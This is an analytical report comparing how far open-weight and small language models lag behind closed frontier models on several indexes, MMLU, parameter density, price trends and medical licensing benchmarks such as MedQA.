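In an analysis dated 3 December 2026, Raschka compares individual releases on a single scale, the Progress Index. Several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind the frontier when their weights came out. The longest of these lags was 175 days, for Amazon's Ergo, which never led the open-weight group. Raschka's figures for Llama 3.1-405B, R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are 71, 130, 95 and 64 days, with no steady trend.

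By contrast, yaroslavvb found in June 2026 that the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had fallen from a peak of 9.8 months, with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lags were shortest within weeks of that peak.

The next table shows how much the indexes disagree about the same models' lags, in months. The Intelligence Index figures come from yaroslavvb, except Kimi K3's, which comes from scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The Progress Index figures are Raschka's. Each ECI lag is measured back to the first closed model with an equal or higher score, using the scores Epoch AI had published by 1 September 2026.

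| Open-weight model | Release | Intelligence Index | Progress Index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | – | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 | – | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | – | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 | – | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 | – | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the lag fell by more than seven months on the Intelligence Index but rose by five months on the ECI. V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 (released in February 2026) on the Intelligence Index but scored slightly below GPT-5 (released in August 2025) on the ECI.

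The mix of tests explains much of the disagreement. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index in July 2026, and open-weight models have improved quickly at that kind of work. yaroslavvb also applied a 2026 version of the index to models from 2024. Its coding and agent tests were built for much later systems, so the older models' scores bunched near the bottom of the scale, where scores are noisy.

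Results from a wider set of tests clarify the role of coding. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, began with the same Intelligence Index and drew a straight line through the falling lag of open-weight models since summer 2024, which reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the calculation for all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis made available, and the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. On the coding index, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most other measures their lag had grown moderately.

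Averaging over 18 measures gives coding less influence, but the 18 aren't independent. Four are composite indexes, so some tests count more than once. The list also includes old mathematics exams on which the best models of both groups score near the top. Once evaluators stop running such an exam on new models, the best open-weight score cannot improve, so the measured lag grows by a month every month without any change in ability. This could account for some of the growth in the lag outside coding. The flat average is still better evidence about general ability than the Intelligence Index alone.

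Dborin treated the projected date of a zero gap as a warning about extrapolation and doubted that open-weight models would catch up by then. On that date, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The ECI scores of September 2026 allow one index and one strict rule to be used for the whole history. In December 2023, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B was nine months behind GPT-4. In June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B still hadn't quite matched GPT-4, and its lag was almost 15 months. Llama 3.1-405B cut the lag to about one month in July 2024, and R1 was again about one month behind in January 2025.

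The lag grew after R1. Ten open-weight models set a new ECI record for their group between May 2025 and July 2026, and at release they were 3.3 to 7.5 months behind. The five from 2025 averaged 5.7 months and the five from 2026 averaged 5.3. With so few releases and such a wide spread, a real change of a month in either direction could go unnoticed.

An analyst can therefore get any of the three trends from one series by choosing where to start:

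- From early 2024 to July 2026, the lag shrank from more than a year to less than five months.
- From January 2025 to July 2026, it grew from about one month to more than four.
- From mid-2025 to July 2026, it was roughly flat, at five to six months.

Measuring from 2023 or early 2024 exaggerates the decline in the lag because the frontier was moving unusually slowly then. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year and that no later model has led for much more than three months. While the best closed score barely moved, an open-weight model could be more than a year behind yet close in ability. Between the releases of Qwen2-72B in June 2024 and Kimi K3, the lag fell from 15 months to 4.4, but the gap to the leading model grew from 3.5 points to 5.2.

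Starting in January 2025 has the opposite problem. DeepSeek released R1 that month, only four months after OpenAI introduced the reasoning models whose approach it copied. That was unusually fast, so almost any later lag looks long by comparison.

The evidence suggests that the lag fell sharply until about the start of 2025, rose during that year and has since stayed roughly level, at about five to six months on broad public measures. Dborin's average over 18 measures and Epoch AI's strict figure of six months for early 2026 are both consistent with this. In coding and agent work, the lag has probably continued to shrink. On private benchmarks it was longer in spring 2026 and had been growing, but no comparison of that breadth includes Kimi K3 or its successor. Cyber tasks are a partial exception to the flat trend. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute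 measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026.

Forecasts of when the lag will vanish deserve little weight. The ones below all used data from between June and September 2026, but they range from that December to never. Dborin's line reached zero in December 2026. scaling01 fitted curves to Chinese and American models and found that they cross in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index and never on the ECI. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. In Mozilla's fit, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones, and the current lag is about 4.4 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, around the middle of 2027.

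Chinese models may have already beaten one forecast. scaling01 estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, would score 161 on the ECI, and projected that Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. On 4 November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out with a higher Progress Index score than Claude Fable 5, whose ECI is 162.5. If the two indexes rank these models the same way, a Chinese open-weight model passed Mythos Preview's level after about seven months, four months ahead of the projection. An ECI score for Kimi K3.1 Pro would test this directly and help show whether the model's short lag at release marks a new decline or comes from the Progress Index's choice of tests.

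## Tracking the smallest and cheapest model that scores 60 percent on MMLU

The most widely quoted measure of how small models catch up is the drop in the size needed to reach a given score. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed the same threshold with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction.

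PaLM is the wrong baseline because a smaller model had already scored above 60 percent. About a week before Google published PaLM, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reported a score of 67.6 percent for DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. The reduction from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini is 18-fold. DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was also smaller than PaLM, but it scored exactly 60.0 percent and so narrowly missed the requirement of a score above 60.

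The table below shows the reconstructed series. The scores for Gopher and Chinchilla come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and those for Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini from Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024). Google, Meta and Alibaba published the figures for their own models. The last column is calculated using the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | Training compute |
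|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 60.0% | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 67.6% | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 69.3% | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 63.4% | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | Not published | 60.3–61.7% | – |
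| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 68.8% | 7.5 × 10²² |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | September 2024 | 1.5 billion | Up to 18 trillion | 60.9% | Up to 1.6 × 10²³ |

Qwen2.5-1.5B may no longer be the smallest model that scores 60 percent on MMLU. Developers have moved on to harder exams, so a smaller model could have passed that mark without anyone publishing the score.

DeepMind and Google did not offer Gopher, Chinchilla or PaLM to the public in 2022, so none of them counts toward the frontier as defined here. If OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was the first public model to reach 60 percent, in November 2022, the lag was about 10 months for a 7-billion-parameter model, 17 months for 3.8 billion and 22 months for 1.5 billion. An earlier OpenAI model may have reached 60 percent first, which would make all three lags longer.

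How quickly the model size needed to score 60 percent shrank depends on where the series starts. It halved about every six months from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, but every three and a half months from LLaMA-65B to Qwen2.5-1.5B. The smallest size barely changed in the year after Chinchilla, then fell from 65 billion parameters to 7 billion in seven months.

Those jumps partly reflect which sizes developers happened to train. Chinchilla scored more than seven points above the threshold, so a smaller model trained the same way might also have passed. Meta's LLaMA-33B, trained on as much text as LLaMA-65B, scored 57.8 percent, so the size needed in early 2023 was between 33 and 65 billion parameters. Even the 18-fold reduction is therefore probably an overestimate.

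Two of the later models also passed 60 percent only narrowly. Microsoft reports 61.7 percent for Mistral 7B in one table and 60.3 in another, and Qwen2.5-1.5B passed by less than a point. Rewording the instructions could push either model's score below 60 percent. Phi-3-mini gives the most reliable date for a small model passing 60 percent because it beat that score by almost nine points.

### Training past the compute-optimal point

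Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted their losses with a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

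Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with fixed compute has to trade the penalty for a smaller model against the penalty for less data. Earlier work had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher was trained on one token per parameter, and PaLM on 1.4.

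DeepMind tested this advice with Chinchilla, which used roughly the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Much of the gap between PaLM's 540 billion parameters and Chinchilla's 70 billion therefore comes from PaLM's poor division of compute between parameters and training text, and is weak evidence of progress over time.

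The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a smaller model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models far past this ratio for that reason. Phi-3-mini received about 870 tokens per parameter, more than 40 times the compute-optimal amount.

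That choice raises the predicted loss only slightly. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute used for Phi-3-mini could have trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 2.03 for that larger model and 2.04 for Phi-3-mini, but the larger model takes 6.6 times as much compute to run. Microsoft compressed Phi-3-mini to about 1.8 gigabytes and ran it on an iPhone 14 at more than 12 tokens a second.

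Extra tokens can't explain the whole reduction, though. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94. A model with Phi-3-mini's 3.8 billion parameters would need about 1,800 trillion tokens to reach that loss, more than 500 times what Phi-3-mini received, because its size alone adds 0.22 to the loss no matter how much text it trains on. Yet Phi-3-mini scored higher than Chinchilla on MMLU.

The formula assumes that every model learns from the same kind of text, but Microsoft credits its result to heavily filtered web pages and synthetic data. Microsoft also tuned Phi-3-mini for chat, while Chinchilla had only the initial training. The figure of 1,800 trillion is very rough. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to training runs that used little compute, then applied it to runs with up to 50 times as much, and found that its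 predictions got worse as the gap grew.

Training compute fell much less than size:

- PaLM: 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion = 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations
- Phi-3-mini: 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion = 7.5 × 10²² operations

Training compute fell 34-fold, while parameter count fell 142-fold. From Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, compute fell only eightfold, and even that overstates the fall, because the total for Phi-3-mini leaves out the compute behind the models that filtered and wrote its training text. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model to pass, is another 60 percent smaller than Phi-3-mini but may have used about twice as much training compute.

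An eightfold fall in 25 months is about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Both figures can be right, because Epoch AI's comes from frontier models, whereas the developers of Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5 used part of their efficiency gains to make the models small.

### Which parameters count

All seven models in the table are dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so "smallest" could mean the fewest active parameters or the fewest total parameters. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, for example, sends each token through two of its 16 expert networks, which uses 6.6 billion of its 42 billion parameters. It scored 78.9 percent on MMLU, and Phi-3-medium, a dense model with 14 billion parameters, scored 78.0 percent. Phi-3.5-MoE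 is about half the size of Phi-3-medium by active parameters but three times its size by total parameters.

Memory use depends on a model's total parameters, so that is the figure to use for judging whether it fits on a laptop. Total parameters are also a better guide than active parameters to what a model knows. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested how many obscure facts open-weight models could recall. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41 percent.

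### The densing law

The 60 percent series follows a single exam and a handful of record holders. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure the same shrinking for all models at once. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

where the effective parameters are the number that a standard reference model would need to get the same scores. A 4-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model.

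To find a model's effective size, Xiao and colleagues first trained small reference models, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a formula like Chinchilla's to their loss on the answers to exam questions. Most of these models were too weak to score above chance, so the researchers used stronger existing models to fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to exam score. They could then convert any model's score to a loss and calculate how large a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to be to reach that loss.

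They applied this to 29 open-weight models, before any chat tuning, on MMLU and four tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first LLaMA models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. By 2024, Google's Gemma-2-9B and the Chinese model MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. A straight line through the logarithm of the highest density to date gives

ln(highest density) = 0.0073 × days + constant

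which means a doubling every ln 2 / 0.0073 = 95 days. The line explains 91 percent of the variation. If the trend held, a model half the size would match today's best open-weight model of a given size in about three months.

The halving time of three and a half months from LLaMA-65B to Qwen2.5-1.5B is close to this. The match is only weak confirmation, because MMLU is one of the five tests and both series include several of the same model families. Xiao and colleagues also found slower growth on MMLU before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with a doubling every 144 days, which fits the slow start of the 60 percent series.

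The measurement has two weaknesses. The largest reference model was trained on at most 50 billion tokens, so estimating effective size at 1 trillion tokens requires extrapolating far outside the data. And because the calculation fixes the token count at 1 trillion, training a model for longer raises its density. Meta trained LLaMA on at most 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better data.

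With the number of training tokens fixed, the reference model's loss can't go below a certain floor, however large the model is. As a real model's loss approaches that floor, its effective size goes to infinity, so near the floor a gain of a point or two on an exam can look like a large jump in density. The good fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the line is fitted to the highest density so far, which can never fall.

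Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models, and that some developers train on data resembling the tests. Their comparison of compressed models also suggests that developers cannot raise density at will. The small models that developers made by pruning or distilling a large one were all less dense than the original, except for Gemma-2-9B.

Li makes the sharpest criticism, separating skills from facts. Reasoning and following instructions are procedures, and better training can fit them into fewer parameters. A model can't work out the founding year of a particular student contest from anything else, so it has to store that fact. Li wrote 1,400 questions about such facts, at seven levels of obscurity, and used them to compare 100 open-weight models released over several years.

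If factual knowledge followed the densing law, models of a given size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month on these questions. They gained 0.13, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. New models therefore recall roughly as many obscure facts as old models of the same size.

Li goes too far in calling this result a falsification of the densing law. Xiao and colleagues made their claim about five benchmarks, four of which mainly test reasoning and programming, and Li accepts that the law holds for procedures. Li's result does rule out reading the law to mean that a model half the size will soon do everything the larger one does.

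### The price of a fixed score

Smaller models are cheaper to run, but the price of reaching a score also depends on chips, software and competition. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) tracks the price of matching GPT-3.5's MMLU score of 64.8 percent. It fell from 20 dollars per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024, when Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B reached that score. That is a drop of over 280-fold, or about 19-fold per year.

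This price is per token, and models differ in how many tokens they use. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a question that an older model answered in ten. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI also used token prices and found that they fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used. It covers graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics and software engineering, and includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

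They then looked at open-weight models alone, because any company can host those and competition leaves little room for profit. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they attributed the remaining price fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms, in which they include better training data and distillation. This part of the price fall is the most comparable with the shrinking of models.

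The newest estimate is also from Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year on average, based on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess.

| Estimate | Fixed score | Price of | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 64.8% on MMLU | A million tokens | November 2022 to October 2024 | About 19-fold |
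| Epoch AI's earlier estimate | Various, on six benchmarks | A million tokens | Three years to 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Various, on three benchmarks | A full benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Various, on five benchmarks | Reaching the score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |

Part of the spread depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. According to Roodman and Bye, the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Their most striking example, a 725-fold fall in under 18 months for a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, comes from this early stage and is much faster than their average.

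Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared scores by difficulty. The cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. Sixty percent on MMLU is now an old and easy score, so the price of reaching it is probably falling at the slow end of these rates, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate the 280-fold fall past 2024.

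The price of reaching a fixed score has fallen, but in Gundlach and colleagues' data, running the frontier model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year because the models grew and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending, so someone with a fixed budget would have seen the frontier advance at about half the published speed.

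### How far models can shrink

Qwen2.5-1.5B passed 60 percent in September 2024. If the size needed had kept halving every 95 days, a model with about 4 million parameters would pass by December 2026. That is smaller than the smallest reference model Xiao and colleagues used. For a fixed score, the trend has to slow at some point.

The limit may come from how much information each parameter can hold. Li cites one estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from models that memorised invented facts, and another of about 3.6 bits. A model with 1.5 billion parameters could therefore store 375 to 675 megabytes of facts if it stored nothing else, and one with 4 million parameters only 1 or 2 megabytes. Storing an institution's founding year within a 500-year range takes about 9 bits, plus those needed to recognise the institution. Li also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a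 large public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

These capacities don't give a minimum size for passing MMLU, because nobody has measured how much knowledge a model needs to score 60 percent without training on the test. Recording which of four options is correct takes 2 bits, so the answers to all 14,079 questions fit in about 3.5 kilobytes, not counting the space needed to recognise each question. A very small model trained on the test could in principle pass it while storing almost no other knowledge.

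Phi-3-mini shows how a model can pass 60 percent on MMLU despite its small size. It beat Mistral 7B by 7 points on MMLU, but on TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge facts, it scored 64.0 percent to Mistral 7B's 75.2. GPT-3.5 led Phi-3-mini by less than 3 points on MMLU and by almost 22 on TriviaQA. Microsoft had removed material such as the results of individual football matches from the training text to leave more of the model's capacity for reasoning.

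Factors other than size also affect how many facts a model stores. Phi-3-small has 7 billion parameters, almost twice as many as Phi-3-mini, but scored 6 points lower on TriviaQA. Li's questions probably also make size look somewhat more important than it is, because Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. But this filtering doesn't explain why newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

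In Alibaba's results, scores drop quickly below the current record size. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a third the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B in the same family, scored 47.5 percent on MMLU. Better data may raise a model of that size above 60 percent, but the model would have to store fewer facts that the exam doesn't test.

A search engine can supply some of the facts a small model can't store. Phi-3-mini answered a question about the next Winter Olympics incorrectly on its own, but got it right when Microsoft connected it to a search engine. MMLU doesn't allow searching, so the smallest model that can pass the exam may be larger than the smallest one that can answer the same questions in everyday use with a search engine.

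## Dating when small and open models passed medical licensing questions

A trainee doctor in the United States needs roughly 60 percent on medical licensing questions to pass, which gives that score a meaning outside AI research that 60 percent on MMLU lacks. An open-weight model first reached that score in July 2023, and one small enough to run on a home graphics card reached it in April 2024. Both dates depend on what counts as a pass and how many attempts the model gets at each question.

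### What counts as a pass

The USMLE consists of three exams, called Steps, which doctors take during medical school and residency. Step 1 is reported only as pass or fail, and Steps 2 and 3 are scored on a three-digit scale, with current minimum passes of 218 and 200, so candidates don't receive a percentage. The share of correct answers needed to pass varies by Step and by version of the exam. According to the USMLE website, it is approximately 60 percent, and AI researchers have used that approximation as a fixed pass mark.

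MedQA mixes multiple-choice questions from all three Steps of the licensing exam but leaves out Step 3's 13 simulated cases, in which the candidate manages a patient on a computer. The usual version of MedQA also gives four answer options per question instead of five. Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested models on both versions in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. With five options, GPT-3.5 scored 47.1 percent and GPT-4 scored 78.6 percent. With four, they scored 53.6 and 81.4 percent. Removing one option raised the weaker model's score by 6.5 points and the stronger model's by 2.8, so a model that barely passes with four options would probably fail with five.

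On the other hand, MedQA seems harder than the official USMLE sample exam. Nori and colleagues bought the sample exam from the exam board, and both models scored about five points higher on it than on four-option MedQA, even though 13 percent of the sample exam's questions refer to images or other media that the models couldn't see. Sixty percent on MedQA is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a pass, but it could be off by about five points in either direction.

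### From BioMedLM to Qwen 3.5 9B

When Jin and colleagues published MedQA in 2020, the best method they tried on the English questions scored 36.7 percent. By December 2022, two models with fewer than 400 million parameters had done better, with BioLinkBERT scoring 45.1 percent and DRAGON 47.5 percent. BioMedLM, which has 2.7 billion parameters, came out that month. Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues trained it only on biomedical papers, then added a component that scored each answer option in turn. It reached 50.3 percent, or 54.7 percent with extra training on Indian medical entrance questions, according to their paper *BioMedLM* (2024), which compares all three models.

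In the same month, Codex, a closed version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained on computer code, also passed. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) showed it five worked examples, had it reason through every question 100 times and took the most common answer. Codex scored 60.2 percent, only two or three questions above the passing mark, and 52.9 percent without the repeated sampling.

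Google had a stronger model, Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that it scored 67.6 percent with a combination of prompting strategies and 60.3 percent with only a few examples. Med-PaLM, a version that Google adapted to medicine, scored 67.2 percent. Google had not made either model available to the public, so they don't count toward the frontier.

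GPT-4 clearly passed in March 2023. The released model scored 81.4 percent with five examples in its instructions and 78.9 percent with none, answering each question once and without writing out any reasoning. The 86.1 percent that later papers often credit to GPT-4 is the score of an unreleased base model, which OpenAI had not yet tuned for chat and safety. In May 2023, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reported that Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5 percent with special prompting and 79.7 percent with five examples and a single answer.

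Meta's Llama 2-70B was the first open-weight model to pass. Liévin and colleagues added it to their paper in September 2023, with a score of 62.5 percent by majority vote over 50 sampled answers per question. Meditron-70B, which its developers had trained further on medical text, reached 70.2 percent that November, also by majority vote. Small models took longer. *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Meerkat-7B and reported that no earlier model of about 7 billion parameters had passed, including the medical models Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B. Meerkat-7B scored 70.6 percent with one answer per question and 77.1 percent by majority vote, with the options in a different order each time.

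Most of the later scores in the table come from Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison of fourteen models. For Google's two MedGemma models, which are versions of its general-purpose Gemma 3 with added medical training, the table uses Google's own figures. Nananukul and Kejriwal report 85.6 percent for MedGemma 4B, while both the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) give 64.4. A 21-point difference on 1,273 questions is too large to be chance. Nananukul and Kejriwal used the model through an outside company's service, which may have run it differently, and Google has little reason to understate its own result.

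| Model | Date | Parameters | Weights | One answer | Several answers or special prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedLM | December 2022 | 2.7 billion | Open | 50.3–54.7% | – |
| Codex | December 2022 (tested) | 175 billion | Closed | 52.9% | 60.2% |
| Flan-PaLM | December 2022 (unreleased) | 540 billion | Closed | 60.3% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Not published | Closed | 81.4% | – |
| Med-PaLM 2 | May 2023 (paper) | Not published | Closed | 79.7% | 86.5% |
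| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | Open | – | 62.5% |
| Meditron-70B | November 2023 | 70 billion | Open | – | 70.2% |
| Meerkat-7B | April 2024 | 7 billion | Open | 70.6% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | Open | 67.5% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | Open | 89.9% | – |
| MedGemma 4B | May 2025 | 4 billion | Open | 64.4% | – |
| MedGemma 27B | May 2025 | 27 billion | Open | 85.3% | 87.7% |
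| GPT-OSS 20B | August 2025 | 21 billion | Open | 85.3% | – |
| Ministral 8B | December 2025 | 8 billion | Open | 77.4% | – |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | March 2026 | 9 billion | Open | 91.9% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Open | 94.4% | – |

In 2023, GPT-4 answered each question with a single letter, but newer models reason at length before answering. Across the four medical exams Nananukul and Kejriwal used, Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question, including the instructions, more than three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of the apparent improvement in small models comes from using more tokens to reason through each question.

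Models have little room left to improve on the exam. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) lists scores of 92 to 99 percent for four recent models, and Nananukul and Kejriwal found that only 12 of the 1,273 questions were missed by all twelve of their main models.

### The lags at 60 and 86 percent

| Threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag | First model of 8 billion parameters or fewer | Lag |
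|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, any method | Codex, December 2022 | Llama 2-70B, July 2023 | 7 months | Meerkat-7B, April 2024 | 16 months |
| 60%, one answer | GPT-4, March 2023 | Meerkat-7B, April 2024 | Up to 13 months | Meerkat-7B, April 2024 | 13 months |
| 86%, any method | GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Up to 25 months | None found | Still open |

The seven-month lag for open-weight models is the least certain of these. It starts on the date when Liévin and colleagues published Codex's narrow pass, but Codex was already in a test programme by then, so the lag could be some months longer. If Codex's 60.2 percent counts as a tie with the pass mark, the first clear pass is GPT-4's, and the lag shrinks to four months.

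If models get only one answer per question, the lag runs from GPT-4 to Meerkat-7B, or 13 months. For open-weight models of any size, that is an upper limit, because a larger model from 2023 may have passed on one answer without anyone publishing the score. The result is firmer for small models, since Meerkat-7B beat the passing mark by more than ten points and the lag is 13 or 16 months depending on the method.

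The 86 percent level causes a different problem, since neither of the best scores of 2023 came from a model the public could use in that form. Bolton and colleagues note that Medprompt, a combination of prompting strategies, later lifted the released version of GPT-4 above Med-PaLM 2. Because that version could reach the level with elaborate instructions, the lag can start with its release in March 2023. Counting from November 2023, when the Medprompt paper appeared, shortens the lag for open-weight models from 25 months to 17.

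Even that estimate may be too long. Meerkat-70B, a larger Meerkat model that Kim and colleagues built on Llama 3 after April 2024, scored 85.8 percent by majority vote, about four questions short of the base GPT-4's 86.1. Other strong open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, came out before Llama 4 Maverick, and one of them may have passed GPT-4's score first.

No model of 8 billion parameters or fewer in these comparisons has a reliable score near 86 percent. Ministral 8B and Meerkat-8B both reached about 77 percent, Meerkat-8B by majority vote. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is just over the size limit, scored 91.9 percent three years after GPT-4's release. That is far enough above 86 percent that a slightly smaller model might reach it too. If the limit is instead what fits on one consumer graphics card, MedGemma 27B reached 86 percent 26 months after GPT-4's release by using extra computation on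 each question. It takes up about 14 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, although Google may not have tested it in that compressed form.

The fairest 2023 baseline is probably the 81.4 percent that any user could get from GPT-4 by asking each question once. Meerkat-70B beat it a little over a year later, scoring 82.6 percent with one answer per question. GPT-OSS 20B, which also fits on one GPU when compressed, took 29 months.

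### How Meerkat-7B learned to pass

Meerkat-7B started as the general-purpose Mistral 7B. Kim and colleagues did not train it further on raw medical text, as the developers of Meditron had done with theirs. They taught it to reason through exam questions, using explanations written by GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 answered about 10,000 questions from the part of MedQA that is reserved for training, explaining each answer step by step. The researchers kept the 9,300 explanations that ended in the right answer and followed the required format.
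2. The researchers cut 18 medical textbooks into overlapping passages and gave each one to GPT-4 along with three MedQA questions as examples. GPT-4 wrote a new question about a patient from the passage, with a correct answer and plausible wrong ones. It had instructions to skip passages that were garbled or contained too little.
3. GPT-4 then solved its own questions step by step. If its answer differed from the one it had first given, the researchers threw the question out. About 78,000 remained.
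4. They added existing material, including 183,000 Indian entrance exam questions and 112,000 cleaned-up exchanges between patients and doctors, and trained Mistral 7B on everything. Three passes through the data took eight data-centre chips about a day and a half.

The finished model runs on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Training it cost far less than building Mistral 7B or GPT-4, so a university group could afford it.

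Kim and colleagues trained each of six models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on three versions of the data to find out which parts mattered. The first version contained only MedQA questions and their answers. Adding GPT-4's explanations for those questions raised MedQA scores by 7.5 points on average, and adding the textbook questions with their explanations raised them by another 5.1. Because the comparison covers six models, the gain doesn't come from a lucky choice of one.

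It is less clear why the textbook questions helped. They increased the number of worked examples from 9,300 to about 87,000, so the 5.1-point gain could come from the textbooks' content, the larger number of examples, or both. The experiment didn't test an equal number of GPT-4 questions written without the textbooks, which would have separated the two effects.

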